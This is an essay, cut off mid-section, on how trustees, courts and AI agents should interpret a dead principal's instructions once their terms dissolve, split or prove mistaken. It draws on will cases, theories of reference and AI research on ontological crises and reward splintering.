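# When a dead person's instructions use concepts that no longer refer

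## How an instruction can outlast its concepts

A posthumous instruction is one that someone gives for others to carry out after the giver dies. Most concern property, such as who gets the house or what a fund should pay for. Some stay in force for centuries, and the longer they do, the more likely it is that their words will no longer refer to anything. People have left money to colleges that later merged, for victims of a disease that later disappeared from the country, for members of a legal class that legislators later abolished, and for a field that turned out not to be a science. In each case, someone still had a duty to spend the remaining money.

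The principal is the person who gave the instructions and has since died. The delegate is the executor, trustee, institution (such as a city or university), or AI system that carries them out. While the principal is alive, unclear wording does little harm, because the delegate can ask what it means. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design about software agents that keep running after their owners die, uses a model from contract theory to describe the living principal's role. No set of instructions covers every contingency, so the principal fills the gaps by noticing when the delegate drifts and correcting it. This oversight ends when the principal dies, although the delegate's daily routine can continue unchanged.

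Judges who interpret wills have long faced this problem. Sitkoff (2018), in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*, calls it a "worst evidence" problem because the witness best able to explain the document is dead. His examples include a bequest of "two hundred thousand dollars ($25,000)", where the testator presumably knew which figure was right. Obsolete words are harder to interpret because the principal may never have imagined the change, in which case even a perfect record of their thoughts on the day of signing would not contain the answer. Hirsch (2009), in *Text and Time*, a study of wills made outdated by later events, notes that a dead person can no longer intend anything, so a court can only work out what they would probably have wanted. Judges often excuse themselves from updating a living person's will on the ground that the person could easily have amended it, but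 that excuse does not apply when the principal is dead and a fund is still paying out.

### Wills and trusts, goals and models

A will takes effect when the person who made it, the testator, dies, and directs where their property goes. In a trust, a person called the settlor gives property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it on the settlor's terms for somebody else's benefit. A testator can create a trust by will, and the trustees may still be following the document after everyone who knew the testator has died. In a charitable trust, the property serves a public purpose, such as relieving poverty or running a school, rather than private beneficiaries. The law has traditionally limited how long a private trust can tie up property but lets a charitable trust last forever, so its wording has far more time to become outdated. Courts can sometimes redirect a failed charitable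 gift to a purpose close to the original, under a doctrine called cy-près.

Wills can also become outdated before they take effect. Until the nineteenth century, Hirsch notes, Britons and Americans typically signed their wills only when death was near, whereas people now sign in the prime of life and may live for decades afterwards. Late Roman law dealt with this problem by making every will void after ten years, a rule that Justinian's code dropped in 529.

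Artificial agents can face a simpler version of the same problem. Researchers describe an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The states come from the agent's world model, or ontology, which is the set of things and states it uses to describe its surroundings and predict what will happen. If O₀ is the set of states in the model, the goal is a function U: O₀ → ℝ. If a more accurate model with states O₁ replaces the first, U assigns no number to anything in O₁, and the agent cannot rank its options until someone translates the goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through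 the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

A will specifies much less than a utility function does. The testator names a few outcomes and leaves the rest unranked, so a trustee whose instructions fail cannot look up the next-best outcome. But both have the weakness that matters here, which is that their vocabulary is fixed at one date and applied at another.

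In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) describe a speculative design in which a living person signs a will and, after the person's death, an AI agent carries it out indefinitely, paying its own running costs. Nobody can alter the signed core of the will after the death, but the agent may move to newer AI models as they appear. Its knowledge of the world can therefore improve while its goal stays in the language of the year the will was signed. Hu and Long list this drift between the model and the unamendable text as an open problem. Their prototype drafts and simulates such wills but never activates them. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever, retouching them so that the feed would never look dated. If social media feeds disappear, that agent would still have the funds and the duty to maintain a feed that no longer exists.

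### How words lose their referents

A word's referent is the thing or things in the world that it picks out. Philosophers disagree about what ties a word to its referent, but the ways a word can lose its referent are easy enough to illustrate.

A dissolved concept once had a referent and now has none. The Supreme Court of Missouri listed several possible examples in *Thatcher v. St. Louis* (1934), including a Massachusetts fund intended partly to benefit fugitive slaves. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States, nobody could be a fugitive slave, though many former slaves were still alive and poor.

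A split concept, such as "mother", has several possible meanings where it used to have one. Sitkoff points out that the egg, sperm and womb that produce a baby can now come from three different people, and that everyone involved may intend still others to be the parents. If a will leaves money to a woman's children and was written when one woman supplied both egg and womb, it may now be unclear whether a child counts as hers because she supplied the egg, carried the child, or was the intended mother.

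A merger makes the institution named in an instruction part of something larger. The Edinburgh School of Arts, founded in 1821 to teach science to tradesmen, became the Watt Institution and School of Arts. In 1885 it was linked with George Heriot's charitable trust to form Heriot-Watt College, according to *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (Kaufman and Blomfield, 2002). For anyone holding money for "the Watt Institution" in 1886, the intended recipient had changed but not closed.

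Gradual drift is the hardest of these to assign a date to. *Thatcher* concerned the will that Bryan Mullanphy, a St. Louis judge, wrote in August 1849. He left a third of his property to the city in trust, to relieve "all poor immigrants and travelers" passing through on their way to settle in the West. The Gold Rush was at its height and cholera had broken out; one boat landed 340 immigrants in a single day. The Civil War, railways that bypassed the city and, much later, immigration quotas reduced the number of settlers passing through, but nobody could name the year in which they stopped coming. The fund's practice also drifted, and from 1920 its managers helped anyone in need, regardless of the direction they were travelling.

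Mullanphy's heirs sued to end the trust. They argued that settlers as a class had "ceased to exist" and that the property, by then worth about a million dollars, should come to them. The judges disagreed. They counted blacksmiths, miners and grocers as settlers, observed that the centre of the American population was still moving west, and pictured poor travellers arriving in Model T Fords. Mullanphy might not have called a family driving to Los Angeles in 1934 settlers. But the case shows that reasonable people can disagree about whether a concept still refers to anything, and that those who argue it doesn't may have a financial interest in the answer.

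### Three kinds of failure

An instruction can fail because it sets an impossible task, even though every word in it still refers. *Thatcher v. St. Louis* mentions an English fund for a hospital and burial place for people sick with the plague, which had not appeared in England for more than 180 years. "Plague" still named the same disease, but there were no patients. If the plague had come back, the trustees would have known at once whom to admit. Their difficulty was what to do with the money in the meantime, and no theory of meaning would have helped them decide that.

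In a changed world, the instruction's words no longer refer to anything, or no longer refer to one thing. The fugitive slaves and Watt Institution cases are examples. Waiting doesn't help, because no future applicant could fit the old description. The line between a changed world and an impossible task is not sharp. Another fund in the Missouri court's list was for redeeming British slaves in Turkey and Barbary, the old European name for the North African coast. The task first became impossible because there were no captives left to redeem, and later the Barbary states were gone too. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the delegate would recognise success if it became possible.

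The remaining failure is a mistaken category, where the world hasn't changed but better knowledge shows that the concept never fitted it. In a deed signed in Edinburgh in 1829, three years before his death, William Ramsay Henderson directed his trustees to spend the residue of his estate on "the advancement and diffusion of the science of Phrenology". Phrenologists held that the brain consists of many separate organs, one for each ability or trait, and that the bumps of the skull show how large each organ is. The trustees printed cheap phrenological books, paid lecturers and took over a museum of skulls and casts. Over the following decades, scientists abandoned the theory.

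One can object that this was no failure, since everyone knew what phrenology was and the trustees could have gone on publishing books about it indefinitely. When relatives went to court, the judges in *M'Lean v Henderson's Trustees* held that the bequest was not void for vagueness or uncertainty. The word "phrenology" still refers to a doctrine, though it never referred to a science of real organs. Henderson called it a science and wanted its "practical application", which suggests that he cared about the organs, but his deed does not settle this. He allowed the trustees not to reprint his favourite phrenological book if changed circumstances made that unwise, but he made no such allowance for the goal itself.

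The remedy may depend on whether the world has changed or the category was always mistaken. If the world has changed, the delegate can trace what became of the original thing, such as the freed slaves, the successor states or the enlarged college, and that history narrows the choice. Phrenology's organs never existed, so the delegate has to work from the principal's reason for caring about them or choose the closest real subject.

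The principal's own understanding is also less useful as evidence when the concept itself was mistaken. If a college has merged, a letter explaining what the donor liked about it is a great help. But if Henderson had left a long explanation of what he meant, it would have described phrenology accurately and repeated its error. His trustees needed an estimate of what he would have thought after learning what they knew. His relatives' lawyers asked for this in December 1880, when they pressed the trustees for a scheme more in line with modern science that would respect "the desire of the Truster had he now been alive". Kaufman and Blomfield record a compromise in which one of the relatives became a trustee and the museum eventually closed. Later trustees read the bequest as covering "anything to do with the head", in the words of the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue entry *William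 Ramsay Henderson Trust, 1954-1973*, and generally used the fund for lectures and publications on neurology. The trust ended in 2012, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Death Masks*.

A mistaken category is also harder to notice than a closed institution. When a school closes, payments to it fail. Phrenology was mistaken, but its museum still drew more than 2,300 visitors in 1886, the year the building was sold, and was doing well judged by attendance.

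The legal and technical literatures start from different failures. Hirsch defines the problem of obsolete wills by events that occur after signing, so the world has changed. In de Blanc's example, only the agent's account of the atoms has changed, so the agent has a mistaken category or something close to it. A delegate needs a new argument before relying on a method built for one case in the other.

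### An invented bequest

In an invented case, an engineer dies in 1985 and leaves a fund in a permanent trust, with the income to be spent on training "citizens of Yugoslavia" as "telegraph operators" at a named technical school. In 1985, every phrase refers to something that exists. Then the country breaks up, the occupation disappears and the school merges into a larger university. The investments do well, so the trustee still has another year's income to spend each January.

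"Citizens of Yugoslavia" has split, and might now mean people who held that citizenship in 1985, citizens of any of the successor states, or whoever lives on the territory. An eighteen-year-old in Skopje is the right age for a technical course but has never been a citizen of Yugoslavia. "Telegraph operators" seems to have dissolved, though a stubborn trustee could reply that anyone can still learn Morse code, so the task is possible but useless. The school survives in some sense as part of the university, which also teaches law and dentistry.

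All these problems arise because the world changed. The engineer was right about what existed in 1985. An instruction to choose students by the shape of their skulls would have relied on a mistaken category, but the bequest contains no such instruction. If each of the three phrases has three defensible readings, the trustee faces twenty-seven possible instructions, and some of them combine readings that fit together badly. For example, a former citizen of Yugoslavia is now well into middle age and may not want to start a course in network engineering.

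## What old words refer to after a category disappears or divides

The number of those twenty-seven instructions that the trustee has to take seriously depends on what ties a word to its referent. On a description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs about it, so the trustee would read the engineer's letters to find out what the engineer believed about Yugoslavia, telegraphy and the school. On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever speakers originally attached it to, even if most of their beliefs about that thing were false, so the trustee would trace what happened to the country, the occupation and the school.

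### Fitting a description or following a chain

To apply a description theory, the trustee needs some way of deciding which of the engineer's beliefs about telegraph operators matter. Suppose the engineer believed that they send and receive other people's messages, in code, over a wire, for a wage. If every part of that belief counts, the phrase now refers to hardly anyone, if anyone. If only the messages and the wage count, it covers the staff of a call centre. The engineer probably left no ranking of these beliefs, having never expected some to be true of a person without the others.

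In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker's beliefs do not determine what a word refers to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and seas are filled with a compound other than H₂O. The compound has a long formula, which he shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid is made of. An Earthman, Oscar₁, and his double on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, have exactly the same beliefs about what they each call "water", and even the same passing thoughts. Putnam held that Oscar₁'s word nevertheless refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

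Putnam argues that "water" had a precise referent even before chemists identified it, because of how people teach the word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, though finding out which liquids are the same may take a great deal of scientific work. An Earthman of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake about the sample. The later discovery corrected the mistake without changing the word's meaning. Putnam credits Saul Kripke with the related idea of a rigid name, which refers to the same thing in every possible situation where it refers to anything.

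Putnam also says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His idea of an elm is the same as his idea of a beech, but when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. This helps a delegate, because money left to plant elms is for elms, however little the testator knew about trees. The delegate should ask a botanist which trees are elms before consulting the testator's diaries.

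Causal theories have trouble with mistaken categories. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives the example of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things released. If a word refers to whatever was present when people first applied it, "phlogiston" may end up referring to air without oxygen, but it actually refers to nothing. Henderson's bequest raises the same difficulty. Phrenologists pointed at bumps on real skulls, so on a crude causal theory "the organ of benevolence" would refer to the patch of brain under a certain bump, and his trustees would have had to concern themselves with a region that nobody has any reason to single out. Papineau also objects that physicists named the neutrino and the quark before anyone had detected one, when they had only a description to go on.

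Pointing is also less precise than it looks. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, repeats the standard worry that someone who points at a cat and says "cat" might be naming cats, furry things or four-legged things, so some description is needed to narrow down the meaning. He also has doubts about Twin Earth, because chemistry leaves no room for a second compound with all of water's properties. He suggests that reference survives error and change when there are no close rival candidates. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that rest on contradictory beliefs, but they still refer to the same city. Where candidates lie close together, as when someone draws the border of a new state across undivided land, a small shift in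 the border may change what the name covers.

The engineer's school is like Jerusalem. A misspelt name or an old address would do no harm, since the engineer could have meant only one institution. The merger is harder because a school has no hidden composition to discover, whereas chemists could discover what makes two samples the same liquid. Neither theory of reference determines whether the university is the same school. "Yugoslavia" is a proper name, the kind of word causal theories were designed to explain, and it still refers to the country that broke up. That answer is exact, but it leaves the fund with no citizens of the right age for the course.

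### Near enough

The American philosopher David Lewis offered a less strict version of the description theory. In Lewis (1972), *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, a detective explains a crime with a story about three unnamed people, X, Y and Z. The story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, so X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis thought that scientific terms refer in the same way, to whatever plays the roles a theory describes.

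Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the formal version. He writes the theory as one sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are its new terms and all the other words are already understood. He then replaces the new terms with variables to get T[x₁, …, xₙ]. An ordered list of things realises the theory if it makes this formula true. If exactly one list does, the terms name its members, and if none does, they name nothing, as with "phlogiston". But if a theory is slightly wrong, Lewis lets the terms name whatever comes nearest to realising it, provided it comes near enough. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, includes this allowance in the definition itself, so "entropy" names whatever has the role that entropy has in thermodynamics, "or near enough".

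Sometimes several things fit a term equally well. In 1970 Lewis held that the term then names nothing, because any choice among them would be arbitrary and scientists could reasonably hope for theories that fit only one set of things. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he leaned instead towards treating such a term as ambiguous, and compared it to the phrase "the moon of Mars", when Mars has two.

The change matters a good deal to a delegate. Under the 1970 rule, if three groups have equally good claims to be the "citizens of Yugoslavia", the phrase refers to nobody, and the gift fails because there are too many possible beneficiaries. Unlike a scientist, who can respond to such a failure by improving the theory, a trustee can't ask the person who wrote the will to revise it.

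It remains unclear how much of the old description something must fit. To answer this, Papineau divides people's beliefs about a thing into those that definitely help define the word, those that definitely don't, and those for which nothing settles the question. For example, perhaps the definition of "atom" says that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, and that each element has its own kind. Nobody ever decided whether it also says that atoms have a nucleus. The word has the same referent either way, because the things that fit the minimal definition, without the nucleus, also fit the maximal one, with it. In general, an imprecise definition is harmless if only one thing satisfies its minimal version and that thing also satisfies its maximal version.

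Harm arises when the minimal version fits several things, as "gene" turned out to fit various kinds of chunks of DNA, or when nothing fits the maximal version, though something fits the minimal one. Scientists once wrongly thought that caloric (heat) and electricity were both fluids that flow between bodies. We now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't, but Papineau doubts that anything about the words or the physics made this choice more correct than the reverse. He suspects that scientists kept a tradition's word when they wanted to look like its heirs and dropped the word when they wanted to break with the tradition.

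"Citizens of Yugoslavia" was harmless in this sense in 1985. Nearly everyone who held the passport also belonged to the state that governed the territory and lived there, so the engineer had no reason to say which of these mattered. "Telegraph operators" is now like "caloric", because something still fits the minimal version of the concept but little or nothing fits the maximal one. Papineau sorts beliefs by asking speakers what they would say if a given belief turned out false, but the trustee would have had to ask before the engineer died. If the choice between "telegraphy has changed" and "telegraphy has ended" is as free as the choice over caloric, the trustee should be wary of the people arguing for each, as the judges in *Thatcher* had reason to be wary of Mullanphy's heirs.

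The same word may also need to be interpreted differently in different sentences. Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, discusses Philip Kitcher's account of Joseph Priestley, who heated an oxide of mercury and called the resulting gas "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen. Kitcher holds that Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas in his apparatus, and to nothing when he relied on the old definition of phlogiston. The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that Priestley believed he was talking about one thing throughout, so Kitcher splits a single intention in two. Still, wills do use words in this way. A testator might leave a portrait to hang "in the school" and money for teaching "at the school", meaning a building in the first clause and an institution in the second, without noticing the difference.

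### Partial denotation

When Lewis changed his mind about ties he was following Hartry Field, whose *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) contains the most useful idea in this literature for a delegate. Field's example is the word "mass" as Isaac Newton used it. Physicists after Einstein distinguish two quantities. Rest mass, or proper mass, which we can write m₀, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass grows with speed v according to

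m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the rest mass. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. Nothing Newton could weigh or time would have shown him that there were two quantities.

Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.6c has a momentum of 0.75 kg·c, whereas rest mass times velocity gives only 0.6 kg·c. He also held that mass does not change with speed, which is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton was referring to, and that his word "mass" partially denoted each and fully denoted neither. Unlike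 an ambiguous word such as "bank", which means a riverbank on one occasion and a lender on another, Newton's "mass" was divided between the two quantities every time he used it.

A sentence that contains such a word can still be true. It is true if it is true under every candidate referent of the word, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. If Newton had put an object on a balance and said that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, he would have been right, because the object was at rest and its rest mass and relativistic mass were therefore equal. If its rest mass was 1.215 kilograms and the same object flew past at 0.6c, its relativistic mass would be about 1.52 kilograms, and the same sentence would be neither true nor false.

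Under this rule, two claims can each be neither true nor false even though their combination is false. This happens with Newton's claims that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass does not change with speed, because no single quantity satisfies both. Similarly, two clauses in a will can each have a sensible reading while no reading lets the delegate obey both.

One can adapt Field's rule to instructions, even though they aren't true or false. A payment complies with an instruction if it complies on every reading, breaches it if it breaches it on every reading, and is otherwise unsettled. So an instruction is still determinate for any payment where all its readings give the same result, even if they give different results for other payments. The rule gives the following results for "citizens of Yugoslavia".

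| Applicant | Yugoslav citizen in 1985 | Citizen of a successor state now | Lives on the territory now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 55 in Belgrade, once a Yugoslav citizen and now a Serbian one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complies |
| Citizen of North Macedonia, 18, in Skopje | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Man of 60 in Toronto, once a Yugoslav citizen and now only a Canadian one | Yes | No | No | Unsettled |
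| Norwegian, 18, in Oslo, with no connection to the region | No | No | No | Breaches |

The trustee can pay the woman in Belgrade and turn down the Norwegian without taking a view on what the old word refers to. This may be of limited use, because the applicants who qualify on every reading are all middle-aged or older. As they die, fewer people will qualify on every reading, and eventually nobody will. The artificial-intelligence researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of divergence "splintering".

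Readings of different words can also depend on one another. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) imagines a community with two symbols, "/" and "\", for the square roots of −1. Nothing settles which symbol stands for which root, but since the two roots differ, whoever assigns one root to the first symbol must assign the other to the second. If a will left half a fund to "citizens of Yugoslavia" and half to "foreigners", the trustee could choose among readings of the first phrase but would then have to read the second to match. Such links may considerably reduce the engineer's twenty-seven combinations.

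In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine disputed Field's account of Newton, arguing that Newton referred to rest mass. Ryan reports that they rejected partial reference only in this case, not in principle. In 1979 Papineau made a more general objection, which Ryan endorses, that our own terms may be as divided as Newton's were. If "rest mass" is later divided, a sentence that is true on both of today's candidate referents may be false on one of the future ones, so we are not justified in calling any sentence that uses an old term determinately true. Field agrees that our terms may be divided. In the 2000 paper he points out that before Newton "heavier than" was undecided between having more mass and having more weight, that Einstein then found a further division in "mass", and that future physicists may find others.

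The objection seems to justify caution, but it doesn't seem strong enough to be a refutation. A new distinction makes an old sentence unclear only if the word's possible new meanings would change whether that sentence is true, and most of them give the same result for the objects Newton weighed on his balance. But a trustee can compare only the readings that someone has thought of, so even if those all give the same result for this year's applicants, the trustee may need to check again for next year's.

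Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that even vague questions have definite answers that we can't find out. On their view, the engineer's phrase may refer to exactly one of the three groups, and a trustee could choose the wrong one every year with no possible evidence of the mistake. Field finds this "beyond belief". The dispute makes little practical difference to the trustee, who has the same evidence either way.

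### Cases that nobody had considered

Field's example differs from the bequest because both kinds of mass existed in Newton's day, although he failed to tell them apart. In 1985 the eighteen-year-old in Skopje had not been born and North Macedonian citizenship did not exist, so it would be odd to say that the engineer's words already partially denoted that student.

One way to carry the idea over is to treat the three readings as rules for picking people out, so that "citizen of a successor state" becomes "citizen of whatever state or states hold the territory". In 1985 the rules picked out nearly the same people. Over the years they have come to pick out increasingly different groups, much as the two kinds of mass differ more at higher speeds. On this version, the engineer did use a divided phrase in 1985, but the division made almost no difference then.

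The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann would probably have resisted even that. In *Verifiability* (1945) he argued that most ordinary words have what he called open texture. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and then give off a new kind of radiation, or what seems to be a cat might grow to a gigantic size. Our rules for "gold" and "cat" don't cover such cases, since nobody had thought of them. He distinguished this from vagueness, which tighter rules can cure. However tight the rules are, something may still happen that nobody considered when making them. "Citizen of Yugoslavia" was a very precise phrase, and in 1985 a clerk with a register could have settled nearly any case. But the register contained no rule for what to do if Yugoslavia ceased to exist. If Waismann is right, the trustee who chooses a rule for the student in Skopje is adding to the meaning of the phrase,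 not discovering a rule that already existed in 1985.

Temporal externalists think that how later speakers use a word can help settle what earlier speakers meant by it. Henry Jackman defended this view in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999). A story by the philosopher Mark Wilson shows why the view is tempting. Islanders who have never seen an aeroplane watch one come down and call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. If they had first found it in the jungle with its crew camped around it, they would have called it a great silver house. Either way, they would feel that they were using their word as they always had. A temporal externalist can accept that feeling and say that the later choice settled what "bird" had meant all along.

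Brown's *On the concept of mass in relativity* (2007) reports that over the previous fifteen years physicists had increasingly given up relativistic mass and used "mass" for rest mass alone. If later usage bears on what Newton meant by "mass", this gives some support to Earman and Fine's view that he meant rest mass.

Jackman's view is harder to apply to the bequest. Nobody began calling network engineers telegraph operators, which is some reason to think the phrase never covered them. "Yugoslavia" is more difficult, because from 1992 to 2003 Serbia and Montenegro formed a state officially named the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, while other governments disputed its claim to be the same country. A trustee who followed later usage in 1995 might have paid only Serbs and Montenegrins, letting the outcome of a diplomatic dispute decide what the engineer had meant ten years earlier. Also, if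 practice after the death can settle meaning, delegates who drift from their instructions for long enough, as Mullanphy's managers did, may turn out to have followed them. Jackman could reply that he means the usage of a whole community, which one fund's managers can't change by themselves. That reply seems fair for Mullanphy's word "travelers" but weaker for a phrase that hardly anyone but the trustees still uses. Courts avoid some of these problems because they have their own rules about which date's meaning counts.

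### Referents and wishes

These theories all concern what a word refers to, but a trustee might know that and still not know what to do. Suppose a philosopher proved that "telegraph operators" still refers, as it did in 1985, to people who send Morse code over wires, and that the fund could train some. The engineer presumably wanted young people to have a skilled trade, and would have been dismayed if the money went on a skill that nobody will pay for. Bishop and Stich (1998) criticise philosophers of science for trying to resolve disputes by making them depend on questions of reference. A trustee who funded the training because of what the term refers to would be making a similar move, and would need a further reason to think that the engineer cared about whatever the term refers to.

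Suppose Oscar₁, from Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, leaves money to supply a dry village with "water", and the cheapest supply is a tanker of XYZ. Suppose also that XYZ is just as good for drinking and growing crops. On Putnam's account XYZ isn't water, so a delegate who sends the tanker has departed from the words of the will, but Oscar₁ very probably would not have minded. If he leaves his daughter a "gold" ring, and the jeweller uses another metal that looks and wears exactly like gold, he might have minded very much. Putnam remarks that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold, not just to look like it. Both words refer in the same way, to a substance with a certain hidden composition, but Oscar₁ cared about the ring's composition and had no reason to care about the water's.

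## Detecting that a goal has come to have several readings

A trustee can consider which reading the engineer would have wanted only after noticing that there is more than one. A clerk who pays "citizens of Yugoslavia" every January could keep using the same application form for years after the phrase began to fit several different groups. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. This was easy to check, and the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, came with it. A police AI trained on that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons.

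Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, calls this splintering. Most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong also describes a test for noticing that a goal has splintered, which a delegate can apply without first settling what the words refer to.

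### Models, refinements and refactorings

In the slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong writes a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as temperature. E is a set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, which lets an agent predict some features from others. In a simple model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and an agent can use the ideal gas law to calculate any one of them from the other three.

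A refinement, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. Physicists refined the gas model by adding the molecules' own volume, which differs from gas to gas. The old environment "a litre of gas at room temperature" then became several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. A map q takes each of these back to the old environment by dropping the new feature. The refined model may also cover environments that the old one left out, which q does not map.

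Now suppose that a goal R gives a score to every old environment. A refactoring of R is a goal R* in the refined model that gives the same score wherever q applies:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

A refactoring restates the goal in terms of new features. It may give any score in cases where the old concepts no longer apply, so most refactorings are perverse. Armstrong considers only natural ones, which someone could state simply using the new features. If two natural refactorings disagree substantially, the goal has splintered. This test compares the goals a delegate might pursue, whereas Field's partial denotation compares the things a word might refer to.

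### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong borrows an example from another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow. An overseer who has noticed only colour and texture tells a machine to count the red objects. The machine also records shape and glow. If each feature has the value 1 when an object resembles a rube in that respect and 0 when it doesn't, then any goal of the form

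α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is a refactoring, because it scores every rube 1 and every blegg 0. However many rubes and bleggs the machine sees, it cannot learn which weights the overseer had in mind. Then someone puts a furry red cube on the belt, one that doesn't glow.

| Goal | Rube | Blegg | Furry red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red things | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count smooth things | 1 | 0 | 0 |
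| Weight all four features equally | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last goal subtracts a point for being red, which is the opposite of what the overseer asked for, yet it still gets every rube and blegg right. It would give a smooth, dark, blue cube a 2, twice the score of a rube. A delegate's perfect record on old cases is therefore weak evidence that the delegate has understood the goal.

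New features don't always cause splintering. If rubes turn out to range from red to reddish purple and the machine starts recording the shade, the natural refactorings still agree about every object in the factory. Splintering is also a matter of degree, since one furry cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs barely changes any count.

### The tests that agreed in 1985

Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Such a person could support Croatia, the party and the federation at once, and had little reason to rank them until Croatia and the federation went to war a few years later.

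In 1985, a clerk handling the engineer's bequest could have tested whether an applicant held a passport from the state governing the territory, was born in the territory, or lived there. All three tests gave the same answer for nearly everyone then, but they now give different answers even for applicants of the right age.

| Applicant, aged 19 | Passport | Birthplace | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
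| Slovenian citizen, born and living in Ljubljana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bosnian citizen, born and living in Berlin | Yes | No | No |
| Swedish citizen, born in Skopje, in Malmö since infancy | No | Yes | No |
| Nepali citizen, born in Kathmandu, living in Zagreb | No | No | Yes |

The passport test itself now has two readings. In the table, a passport from any successor state passes, but a trustee who insisted on the old federal passport would turn down all four.

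The tests sometimes disagreed in 1985 too. A Yugoslav working in a Stuttgart car factory held the passport and had been born in the federation, but lived in West Germany. If the engineer had such a cousin and always called the cousin a Yugoslav citizen, that would be good evidence against the residence test. A trustee looking for the right reading should therefore search the old records for odd cases, since the ordinary ones fit every reading.

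Features that never varied are even easier to miss. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and ends up replacing people with robots, because everyone in its examples was human and it never learned that this mattered. Likewise, the engineer had no reason to write that telegraph operators should be people, though a program can now send Morse code. One safeguard is to penalize any departure from the old background. Applied strictly, this would stop the fund altogether, since every original case also dates from 1985 or earlier. Someone still has to decide which background features may change.

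### Going back to the original cases

A series of natural changes can add up to one that isn't natural. Suppose that in the factory's training examples every red object is a cube and every cube is red, and that the overseer's model records only colour. The machine then moves to a wider world in which colour and shape vary independently. It naturally goes on counting red objects, and naturally continues to do so when it later begins to record shape as well. But if it compares its final model directly with the training examples, it finds that they fit "count cubes" just as well. The goal had splintered into two readings, and by changing in two steps the machine kept one without detecting the other.

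Trustees can do the same with paperwork. In 1986 a clerk shortens the application form to a passport number, because birthplace and address never change the result. After the break-up, the trustees agree to accept the passports of successor states. Years later an auditor asks for birthplaces and addresses, and one applicant turns out to be a Bosnian citizen who was born in Berlin and has always lived there. The student plainly qualifies under the fund's rules, so nobody sees a problem. If the trustees had checked the people who counted as citizens in 1985, they would have found that the birthplace test fit them about as well as the passport test.

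Trustees should still consider some of what has been decided since 1985. If a court has ruled on a disputed applicant, the ruling gives them another case that any reading has to fit. The clerk's shorter form gave the trustees no new cases and hid some of the old evidence.

### Measuring disagreement and acting on it

*Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) describes a way for an AI to measure how far its candidate readings diverge. Each reading i gets a weight wᵢ, which is higher if the reading is simple and fits the original cases well. Let Vᵢ be the best score the delegate could achieve by pursuing reading i alone, and let V be the best score it could achieve on the weighted average of all the readings. The disagreement can then be written as

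D = Σ wᵢVᵢ − V.

D is never negative, because no single plan can do better on a reading than that reading's own best plan.

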